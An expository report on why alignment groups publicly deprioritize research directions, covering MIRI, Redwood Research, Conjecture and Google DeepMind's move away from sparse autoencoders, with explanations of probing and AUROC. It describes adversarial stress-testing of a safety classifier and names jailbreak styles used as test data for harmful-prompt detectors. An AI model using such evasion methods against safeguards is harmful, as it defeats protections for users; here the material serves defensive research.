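# Public announcements that an alignment research direction is being deprioritized

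## What a deprioritization announcement is

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain the behaviour of AI models from their internal workings, announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool in which much of its field had invested heavily. The blog post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported disappointing test results and explained why the team was turning to other work.

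A deprioritization announcement is a public statement in which a research group says it will put less effort into a research direction and explains why. This report covers announcements by groups working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Such announcements are uncommon. More often, a line of work ends when researchers move to other projects and stop publishing on it. Decisions to delay a product, hold back a model's release or pause a training run are not research deprioritizations, because they concern a particular system rather than a research direction.

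### What it is confused with

A negative result is a finding that a method failed a test or did not beat a simpler one. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a stricter definition for machine learning. Researchers start by assuming that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems, and a negative result is an experiment that fails to overturn that assumption. Karl and colleagues also count findings that established methods are worse than people expected. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple techniques could match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, though they could not rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere. A paper reporting a negative result need not say what its researchers will work on next.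 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote this paper and also signed the Google DeepMind post, which announced a decision.

A deprioritization announcement differs from a retraction, which formally withdraws a published claim, usually because of error or misconduct. A group that deprioritizes a direction may stand by everything it published on it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is the nearest thing to a retraction in this story, but it is milder. In it, researchers who had posted early findings a few months before told readers that their results were "now substantially more negative". This corrected what people should believe about one specific question, which is separate from who should work on it.

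In a silent pivot, a group changes direction without publishing a statement or reasons, so outsiders have to infer the change. *Appendices to the live agendas*, part of a 2023 survey of alignment research, lists ideas that seemed dead under the heading "Graveyard". One entry, "Redwood interp?", is a guess that the nonprofit lab Redwood Research had given up its interpretability work. The survey marks two projects at another organization "Present state of research unknown". Such inferences are easily wrong, even about work in progress. One researcher replied under the post that the survey's description resembled nothing they had ever done.

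Then there is the outside critic's verdict. Redwood had also run a project on adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples built to make it fail. On the Effective Altruism Forum the user Dan H called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising", and pointed to almost a decade of failed defences against such examples in image recognition. The verdict can cover a whole field, as in *What just happened?*, an essay that refers to alignment's "current failed paradigm". Critics may well be right. But they have no say over the effort in question, and they usually have not sunk years into the method themselves. A team that announces a deprioritization is arguing against its own past investment, which gives its statement some extra credibility. (Some, because a team that already wants to move on also has a motive to find the evidence convincing.)

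Individuals sometimes publish something close to a deprioritization announcement. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (boristhebrave, 2025) collects an independent researcher's sabbatical projects that failed quickly but were still instructive. It reports negative results and one person's change of plan, but no group reassigned anyone.

### Five parts of an announcement

Any announcement can be taken apart into the same five pieces, though many leave one or two of them out.

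| Part | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Decision | What the group will do less of, and how much less |
| Evidence | The results and observations behind the decision |
| Scope | Which work, whose effort, for how long |
| Reason for the group's own choice | Why this group, with its people, tools and alternatives, prefers other work |
| Reopening conditions | A stated result or event that would make the group return |

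People most often misread a deprioritization announcement by considering only the decision and the evidence. They then take the announcement as proof that the method does not work and that nobody should pursue it.

Even when a group presents plenty of evidence, the experiments in its post may not be the whole basis for the decision. In the discussion under the March 2025 post, Nanda wrote that the headline experiment was only one factor in his change of mind. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment was evidence of. He argued that if an ordinary classifier beats an SAE, people should think less of interpretability in general for that task, not only of SAEs. A reader therefore has to judge both how strong a result is and which belief it bears on.

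Scope matters most when a word has a broad and a narrow sense. "We are moving away from X" could mean that a team is abandoning a tool entirely, or that it will stop trying to improve the tool but keep using it regularly, as the Google DeepMind team intended to do with SAEs.

Groups often deprioritize a direction because of comparative advantage, the idea from economics that a group should do the work where its edge over others is largest, even if that means dropping other work it does well. Suppose a team inside an AI company could make three useful findings a year with some method, or six by studying unreleased models that only it can access. A university group could make two a year with the method and none on the unreleased models. The company team should leave the method to the university group, even though the company team is better at it. Its decision to do so would not be evidence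 against the method.

Stating the conditions under which a group would resume the work keeps readers from later treating its decision as final. The useful conditions are ones an outsider could check, such as a new version of the method beating a named competitor on a named test. "If something important comes up" commits a group to very little, though it does tell readers that the group might return to the work.

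### Why such decisions usually stay private

Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, pointed out that no one can tell how many studies in a given research area were done but never reported. In the extreme case he described, journals contain the 5 percent of studies that reached statistical significance by chance, and the other 95 percent sit in file drawers.

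Measuring how many results go unpublished requires a complete list of the studies that researchers ran. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used a list of 221 survey experiments that an American programme had approved after peer review and then carried out. About 60 percent of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20 percent of those with null results. The main obstacle was that researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null results, rather than that journals rejected them. Among the studies that researchers did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication.

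Franco and colleagues also classified emails from 26 researchers who had found null results and written no paper. Fifteen thought a null result could not be published. Nine had lowered the study's priority and moved on to other projects, which is deprioritization without an announcement. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, so their null results are missing from the published record.

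These percentages come from social scientists running one-off surveys and need not carry over to alignment, but the incentives look similar. Karl and colleagues describe machine learning researchers who quickly abandon a new method once it fails to beat the best existing one, because a paper on it is unlikely to be accepted. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, lists further deterrents: the time a write-up takes away from other work, the lack of citations, and funders who prefer good news. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures in the file drawer was rational when looking one up took more resources than repeating it. That argument is weakest where repetition is expensive, as with SAEs, which have to be trained on a large model at substantial cost before anyone learns whether they help.

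A decision to stop a research direction is even less likely to be published than a null result. A null result can become a paper, and a few workshops solicit them, but a decision about where people will spend their next year has no natural venue. Smith and colleagues described their post as a set of research snippets that they did not consider a good fit for a paper, and it came out as the second instalment of an informal series, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*. A team without such an outlet, or without the standing to expect readers, has little reason to write a similar post.

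Some reasons for silence are better than others. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a register of planned experiments with a venue that would publish negative results, but largely rejects the idea. It objects that writing up failures takes time, that some safety work is private, and that gaps in a public map of the field could steer novices towards dangerous research. As easier alternatives, it suggests small grants for write-ups and public advocacy of negative results by higher-status researchers.

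When a group drops a research direction without saying so, outsiders repeat the work. Karl and colleagues compare the machine learning community to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback, and note that the repeated attempts use up money and computing power as well as time. Gaps in the literature also become hard to interpret. A student who finds no papers on an idea cannot tell whether nobody has tried it or several groups tried it and dropped it, and the sensible next step is different in each case. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes this complaint about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations, saying that because of its secrecy, "nobody really knows what they've tried and failed/succeeded at" in some research areas.

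Readers need to know a failed project's methods as well as its outcome. According to the proposal for a register, a past failure is close to no evidence if one doubts that the team did the work competently. Readers can also seldom rely on a third party's check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, but that would still be low.

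### Terms for reading the evidence

The best-known announcement is based on a comparison of two ways to read a model's internal state. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry the information the model uses, but a person can rarely interpret a single number on its own.

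A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, is a fixed direction *d* with a strength *f* that varies from token to token. For an activation *x* the SAE produces an approximation

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where *b* is a constant and nearly all of the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small:

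loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents with non-zero strength)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Some versions penalize the total size of the strengths instead of counting them. With λ at 0.1, an approximation that uses two latents and leaves an error of 0.25 has a loss of 0.45. One that uses five latents and cuts the error to 0.01 has a loss of 0.51, so training favors the first, which is sparser but less accurate. Dictionaries are large. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google language model.

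Researchers hope that training for accuracy and sparsity will make each latent match one concept a person can understand, but the loss doesn't directly reward that match. Smith and colleagues point out that there is also no list of the model's "true" concepts to check a dictionary against, so they turned to a downstream task that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting requests with harmful intent.

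For a task like that, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe. Researchers collect examples labeled harmful or harmless and fit a weight for every number in the activation; the weighted sum is the probe's score. The SAE version applies the same kind of classifier to a handful of latents. The probe uses labels from the start, whereas the SAE learns its dictionary without them. The linear probe is the baseline, the simpler method that a new method must beat to show it is useful. A poorly chosen baseline can make the new method look better than it is. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

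Test data also matter. If all the questions in a training set happen to be harmless, a probe can do well by detecting question marks, and testing it on more data from the same source will not reveal this. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from different sources than the training data, and a probe that relies on a coincidence in the training set tends to fail on them.

The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in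 five of the six pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Small differences in AUROC near 1 are larger than they look. An AUROC of 0.999 means that the detector misorders one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless requests, while 0.95 means that it misorders fifty. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. If harmful requests are rare, a detector with a very high AUROC can still produce more false alarms than real ones.

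## Early cases, 2018 to 2024

The announcements before March 2025 came from three small organizations outside the big AI companies. Two relied on grants and donations, and the third was a startup that also wanted investors. None of the announcements depended on a comparison between a probe and an SAE, and one included no experiments.

### MIRI's secret project

MIRI had worked for years on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how a reasoning system can think about itself and the world it is part of. In 2017 it told donors that it would also explore new directions. Its *2018 Update* (2018), written mostly in the voice of its executive director, Nate Soares, described the goal of these directions as "deconfusion". MIRI hoped that if researchers could say precisely what words like "optimization" mean, the people who later built very powerful AI would understand what they were building.

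Today's AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers to reduce error without anyone choosing what the numbers mean. MIRI looked for a different foundation that people could understand and aim at a goal from the start. It also tried to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and turned some hard alignment problems into software experiments. The staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language that theorists like. Soares admitted that none of this work would be sorting cat pictures any time soon, but wrote that nobody on the project expected it to end soon.

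In the same post MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them. Soares wrote that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful systems, and that it is hard to tell in advance which insights will. He added that researchers who worried about this shied away from their own ideas and reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time MIRI thought it didn't have. MIRI also expected the policy to make it harder to hire and to convince donors, reduce the feedback it received, and slow the progress of outsiders who could have used its ideas. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the step useful if only because others would learn its consequences.

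In December 2019, MIRI still felt that its research project was making steady progress, although the concrete results disappointed it. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project "has, at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. MIRI disclosed no particular result that had changed their minds, so outsiders could not check the judgment. Part of the reason was that they thought the work was moving too slowly for the time left before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Soares argued that a group facing such a deadline should drop a slow project for one with a real chance of finishing in time.

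Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. The difference matters to anyone considering a similar idea, because another team could still succeed if the execution was at fault but not if the theory was wrong. Since MIRI had kept the work private, nobody outside could help find the cause.

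MIRI also described the change more gently elsewhere. It opened the strategy update by reporting "limited progress". Nine days later, in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told subscribers that the staff had made less concrete progress than they expected and were scaling the work back. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought the change was modest.

The decision covered only the directions begun in 2017. MIRI continued to publish work in the older tradition, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents and their environments. One forum user nevertheless described the update as MIRI giving up its approach to agent foundations, and a MIRI employee replied that MIRI was not scaling that work back. MIRI set no conditions for reopening the 2017 work, but said it might be rescued if someone found and fixed a mistake in the group's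 approach.

Some of MIRI's staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others explored new ideas. MIRI later said that it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting both research programs on a smaller scale. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, partly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Long afterwards, a MIRI employee, speaking only personally, wrote that a research push they dated to 2020 and 2021, which seems to be this one, had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing.

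### Redwood Research corrects itself

Redwood Research worked in the open, so outsiders can follow its change of mind experiment by experiment. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to make an AI system extremely reliable at avoiding one kind of mistake, as practice for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. In their harmless stand-in task, a language model continued a short story by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors then wrote injurious continuations that slipped past the classifier, using a tool that suggested which words to swap. The team added these to the training data, retrained the classifier, and set its threshold so strictly that it rejected more than half of all continuations.

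After several thousand such examples, contractors using the tool took 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. The estimated failure rate on ordinary story prompts fell from 0.003 to 0.002 percent, but the error bars were wide enough that the difference may be due to chance. In May 2022 Redwood presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce a serious risk. A commenter objected that one doubling was small for a project meant to make failures almost impossible to find.

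That September, in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team conceded the point. It wrote that the tone of its first post had been too positive, regretted the misleading impression, and put a notice at the top of the original. It also reported two quick follow-ups:

- The classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5 it passed more than 99 percent of the tool-made examples in the validation set, although labelers had marked 79 percent of those in the training set as injurious.
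- It still missed blatant cases. In about 40 minutes a colleague built a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 percent.

Redwood doubted that it had shown even a negative result about adversarial training, because its own choices could explain the outcome. The models were small and had only about 6,000 adversarial examples to learn from. The team told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so the contractors wrote mostly about borderline injuries and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. During the final round of data collection, the team updated the model only once, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples. The team worried about systems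 that can avoid causing harm but cause it anyway, and the task was a poor stand-in for that danger because a classifier that misreads a sentence fails for lack of ability.

Redwood gave up this task but kept the method, which it still called one of the most promising routes to AI that is safe when stakes are high. It moved to simpler problems whose answers a computer could check, which avoided slow rounds with human contractors. When a reader asked why it did not fix the mistakes it had listed, Redwood replied that this would have meant starting from scratch and that it could learn faster in toy settings. The list still has some value for deciding whether to reopen the work, since another team could fix each mistake and see whether the classifier holds up.

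The September post was therefore more a correction than a deprioritization. Redwood seems to have deprioritized its adversarial training project later, with less explanation. By March 2023, outside critics understood that it had largely dropped the project.

### Conjecture after eight months

Conjecture, a startup with three founders and five early employees, set out in March 2022 to solve alignment before very capable AI arrived. That November, its leaders wrote in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

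Conjecture's interpretability work was one of those efforts. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so Conjecture proposed studying a different unit. In many networks, a neuron is either off or passes on its input in proportion. Each pattern of on and off neurons defines a region, called a polytope, within which the network computes a linear function. The team found that these regions mixed unrelated meanings less than neurons did. But it could not say how anyone would use them to interpret a network better, and it judged their current practical use negligible. Conjecture wanted "affordances", concrete things that researchers could not do before. A similar demand, for usefulness on downstream tasks, later counted against SAEs.

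Another line of work treated models like GPT as simulators of the many kinds of people and processes that could have produced a given text. The post that introduced this idea was popular, but experienced researchers told the company that it did not help them, and the company thought its months of work had produced only one main output. Refine, an incubator meant to produce radically different research agendas, was better at introducing people to the field than at producing agendas.

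No experiment had gone wrong. The evidence was the leaders' own judgment against a very high bar, and someone more patient could have read the same record differently. In a comment on the copy that Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted on the Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site, the researcher Alex Flint wrote that alignment has always been a long slow slog, and that the people who made progress had stared at the problem for long periods. If he was right, eight months was too soon to rate the work poorly, and Conjecture's remedy of much shorter research cycles could make things worse.

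Refine was the only program that Conjecture explicitly stopped. Conjecture said it would run no new cohorts in the foreseeable future, and the next day it published a separate account, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). It also announced a single unifying agenda and faster publication. It said it was limiting itself to one agenda because of funding and still believed in a broader portfolio of bets. This explanation gave readers little information about the lines of work that the single agenda displaced.

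Interpretability was still part of the new plan, and Conjecture then produced some of the early research on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic's interpretability team cited the following year. Conjecture soon moved away from interpretability too, before most of the field took up sparse autoencoders, and turned to systems built to reason in humanlike steps. By the time it published *2 Years*, it was selling AI reliability to businesses.

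### The informal update

MIRI, Redwood and Conjecture each wrote an essay about themselves. Interpretability teams inside AI companies used a shorter format, regular bulletins of unfinished work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team asked readers to treat its results like those of a colleague talking for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Some items would grow into papers, and others were too minor to write up.

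These bulletins let Anthropic write candidly about a method it was still pursuing. Dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, was then its leading candidate for separating the overlapping concepts inside a model. The team had found SAEs fragile and sensitive to training settings, and wrote that a large investigation would either find what it was looking for or lead to "a significant update against this decoding approach". This resembles a reopening condition in reverse, since the team described in advance what would count against the work, though it named no test or threshold. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for January also had a section on the team's priorities, and in April Anthropic used the same format to advertise jobs.

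In April 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published its Progress Update #1, crediting Anthropic's bulletins as the inspiration. The team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The update collected work that fell short of the team's bar for a paper, including early steps on larger projects, replications of other people's work and negative results. The team wrote that it expected to be wrong about some of it.

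Some of the snippets tested other people's advice. Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra training term meant to revive latents that never switch on. The DeepMind team found that it did worse than the existing remedy, resampling, which re-initializes those latents. Rescaling the term made it competitive but gave no compelling reason to switch. The team adopted one training setting from a later list of Anthropic's recommendations and left the others. It had also tried SAEs on tiny artificial models, where the answers would be easier to check. One kind of model proved very hard to build in a useful form, and another was too simple to reveal much about language models.

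The longest snippet on usefulness gave mixed results for steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push its output in some direction. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda reported that a single SAE latent for anger steered GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, better than the vector from earlier work. For steering toward weddings, the latents that looked relevant to a human made a much worse vector than the original, though removing a few plainly irrelevant latents from the original improved it. Conmy and Nanda also wrote that mechanistic interpretability was "not currently very useful for downstream applications", almost a year before their team cited downstream tests as a reason to deprioritize SAEs.

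A journal would probably not have accepted any of these items on its own. Publishing them in the bulletin took the team little time and saved other SAE researchers from repeating the same trials. However, no reviewer has checked these quick experiments, and people who quote a result may leave out the warning at the top. The April 2024 update reported failures within a program that the team intended to continue, and it did not announce a change of direction.

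### What announcing costs, and who can afford it

The effect on reputation is the best documented. Conjecture admitted that it had polished its work too much, partly because it did not want to embarrass itself. The DeepMind team told readers that it would not stake its reputation on the research in its snippets, which limits the harm if the work turns out to be wrong. Redwood's correction received 143 points on the forum LessWrong and the original post received 142, so the correction seems to have been at least as well received as the original claim. BlueDot Impact made an audio version of *Takeaways From Our Robust Injury Classifier Project* for students on its AI safety courses, who may first learn of Redwood through this failure, though it is unclear whether that hurts Redwood.

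Groups clearly worry about money, but none of the three reported losing a grant over its announcement. Conjecture said it had spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, and that this had slowed the research. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, later had to defend its output per dollar against critics, and replied that about a third of the $20 million they counted had paid for running a shared office. Admitting failure may make such arguments harder to win, but this is only an inference.

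MIRI did not need to ask for money when it wrote "largely failed." By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, and a funder had just added $563,000, against spending of a little over $7.4 million. In its summary of the update, MIRI called its funding situation good, and it chose not to run a winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors. This security may have made it easier to be blunt, but we can't know whether MIRI would have been as blunt in a poor year.

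There is a little evidence about the effects on staff. MIRI had used its 2018 post to recruit engineers, and two years later some of its people left because it was moving away from the work that suited them. Conjecture's leaders wrote that after months of all-out effort, the last thing anyone wants to hear is that it wasn't good enough. Neither organization published anything about morale afterwards. A public announcement probably hurts somewhat more than a private decision, since colleagues elsewhere learn which project failed, but that too is inference.

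Confidentiality limits the evidence a group can give in its announcement. MIRI announced that its project had failed without revealing what the project was, which made the announcement nearly useless to other researchers. Conjecture promised to publish faster, except for information it considered dangerous to spread. A team in a large company presumably faces a further constraint, because its strongest reason for changing direction may come from a model the company has not released.

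The clearest benefit of these announcements is credibility. One reader praised Redwood for not "doubling down on trying to always frame one's research in a positive light". Nanda praised the candor of the Conjecture post and wished that more groups would publish rough results. He suggested that organizations outside academia can do this more easily, because academics risk losing credit if a rival finishes their half-done idea first. ML Retrospectives, a project that invited machine learning researchers to reflect publicly on their own past papers, similarly argued that a retrospective signals openness, which employers usually value. These are the opinions of sympathetic readers and organizers, and nobody measured whether trust in the groups rose.

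The claim that openness brings better collaborators rests mostly on inference. MIRI expected secrecy to make hiring harder and feedback scarcer, which implies that disclosure does the reverse. Conjecture advertised more than nine jobs at the end of its retrospective, and DeepMind's team later posted a hiring notice in the same series as its progress updates. Both groups evidently thought that candor about failure would not scare applicants away.

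The bluntest early admissions came from small groups that depended on grants, while teams inside large companies reported only modest failures in work they were continuing. This is surprising because company teams should find such announcements easier. Their salaries don't depend on one research agenda, and they can move people to another project without asking a donor. One explanation is that a small field has few funders, who often know the bad news already, so a group risks little with them by publishing it. Redwood thanked Holden Karnofsky for detailed feedback on its correction when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, one of its main backers. Another explanation is survivorship bias. All three groups were still hiring, or at least solvent, when they published, and a group that runs out of money in the middle of a failing project may never write the post.

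## The evidence against sparse autoencoders up to March 2025

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract a large number of interpretable latents from a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The most ambitious hope was to find a latent for every concept in a model, so that researchers could go down the list and look for deception or dangerous knowledge. Marks later wrote that many people, maybe most, had been excited about SAEs as a stepping stone to this plan, known as "enumerative safety". Others had more modest hopes, such as better detectors, a way to delete specific knowledge from a model, or finer control over what it writes. Few people had compared SAEs with simpler methods for any of these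 uses. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could list only three papers in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they had not.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that they could measure objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose to detect whether a user's prompt asks for help with something harmful, and to test the detectors on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to perform better on new data than a linear probe, which draws on every number in the activation and so should pick up more coincidences from its training data.

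The team labeled prompts as harmful or harmless according to what the user wanted. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals, and these still counted as harmful if the model complied. The team also made harmless prompts by adding an instruction to harmful text, such as asking only how many words it contained. A detector that reacted to alarming vocabulary would therefore miss some harmful prompts and flag some harmless ones.

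| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" persona, an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant" and the "Pliny" prompt |
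| Instructions that make a prompt innocent | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 training, 1,014 validation | 3,850 |

When the team had both strong and weak jailbreaks of a similar type, it trained on the weaker ones to make the out-of-distribution test harder.

All the activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the version of Gemma 2 9B that Google trained to follow instructions. A prompt has one activation per token, so the team had to reduce many scores to one. Taking the highest score in the prompt generally worked best. Using only the marker that ends the user's turn did about as well, and the team guessed that the model's information about the request collects there.

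The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

The probes built on SAEs did worse. The simplest used only the latent that best separated the two classes, and according to the post's summary, these single-latent probes could not even fit the training set. The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind had trained on ordinary text and never on the model's own replies in conversation. It therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones by briefly continuing their training on it. The two approaches helped about equally, and the team used the fine-tuned SAEs from then on because they were quicker to make. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best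 single latent came close to matching that probe. Further variations, such as re-initializing some of the latents before fine-tuning, made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues found this curious and wondered whether their setup was too noisy to show a difference.

They then let the probe use between 2 and 50 latents, a method called k-sparse probing, where k is the number of latents. The post's summary puts the number needed to fit the training set at about 20, while its results section describes five or more as largely closing the gap to the linear probe, with a small gap remaining. The numbers may differ because fitting the training set and coming close to the linear probe are different standards, but the post doesn't reconcile them, so neither is safe to quote alone. Both passages agree on the more important finding, which is that the k-sparse probes did nearly perfectly on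 data like their training data and distinctly worse on the OOD set, while the linear probe transferred well, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

To help locate the problem, the team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's approximation x̂ of each activation *x*. This probe could use every number in the approximation, so if it did worse than the original probe, the SAE had probably discarded something relevant. Its AUROC was only about 0.002 lower on in-distribution test data, but on the OOD data it was 0.048 lower with the original Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. If the original probe scored 0.999, the OOD scores were roughly 0.95 and 0.96.

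### Other tests of probing

Anthropic's interpretability team had published a similar comparison in October 2024, with results more favorable to SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They gave their SAEs extra biology text during training and recorded each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. On synthetic test prompts, the SAE classifiers matched or slightly outperformed classifiers trained on raw activations. The largest gain came on prompts the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On these, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. On a dataset called "human", however, the raw activations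 did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues described raw activations as a strong baseline and possibly the better choice when performance matters most.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether such advantages hold across many tasks. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a headline ran on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran most of the experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were five standard classifiers, from logistic regression (a linear probe) to small neural networks, all trained on the raw activations.

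It would have been easy to flatter the SAEs by trying many of them and reporting the best. Instead, the researchers imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset they picked whichever baseline did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. Then they added SAE probes to the list of candidates and chose again. The change in the test score is what a practitioner gains from having SAEs available. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. (It can fall because the method that looks best on validation data is sometimes worse on the test.)

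They had expected this, since SAEs discard some information and a probe with plenty of data doesn't need help. SAEs seemed more likely to pay off when a good probe was hard to train, so they made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the number of training examples, to as few as two.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
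- They tested on prompts that differed systematically from the training prompts, using eight datasets.

None of the first three produced an average gain from SAEs. On the shifted prompts, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

In one of the shifted datasets, a promising latent failed when the language changed. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one SAE latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On prompts translated into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate at all on the French one. A person reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to expect this. In Anthropic's results, by contrast, the SAE classifier performed better than the baseline when the language changed. The SAEs,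 tasks and baselines all differed, so it is hard to say which of them explains the different results.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined Anthropic's baseline, for which Bricken and colleagues had summarized the raw activations the same way as the latents, by taking the highest value of each number across the prompt. This is reasonable for latents but not for the individual numbers in an activation, and it worked poorly as a baseline. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that took maxima over the prompt beat baselines that read only the last token 19.6 percent of the time. SAE probes that read only the last token had won 2.2 percent of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of probe might improve both methods. Without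 access to Anthropic's data, Kantamneni and colleagues could not rule out that the bioweapons task was one of the few on which SAEs win.

The same team compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the differences were much smaller than the scatter and not statistically significant. Much of the field's effort had gone into improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, so the result was unwelcome to people who expected these gains to carry over to probing.

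Smith and colleagues also wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior. They gave the finding one sentence and no figures, so it agrees with the other results but doesn't show how large the gap was.

### Finding faults in datasets

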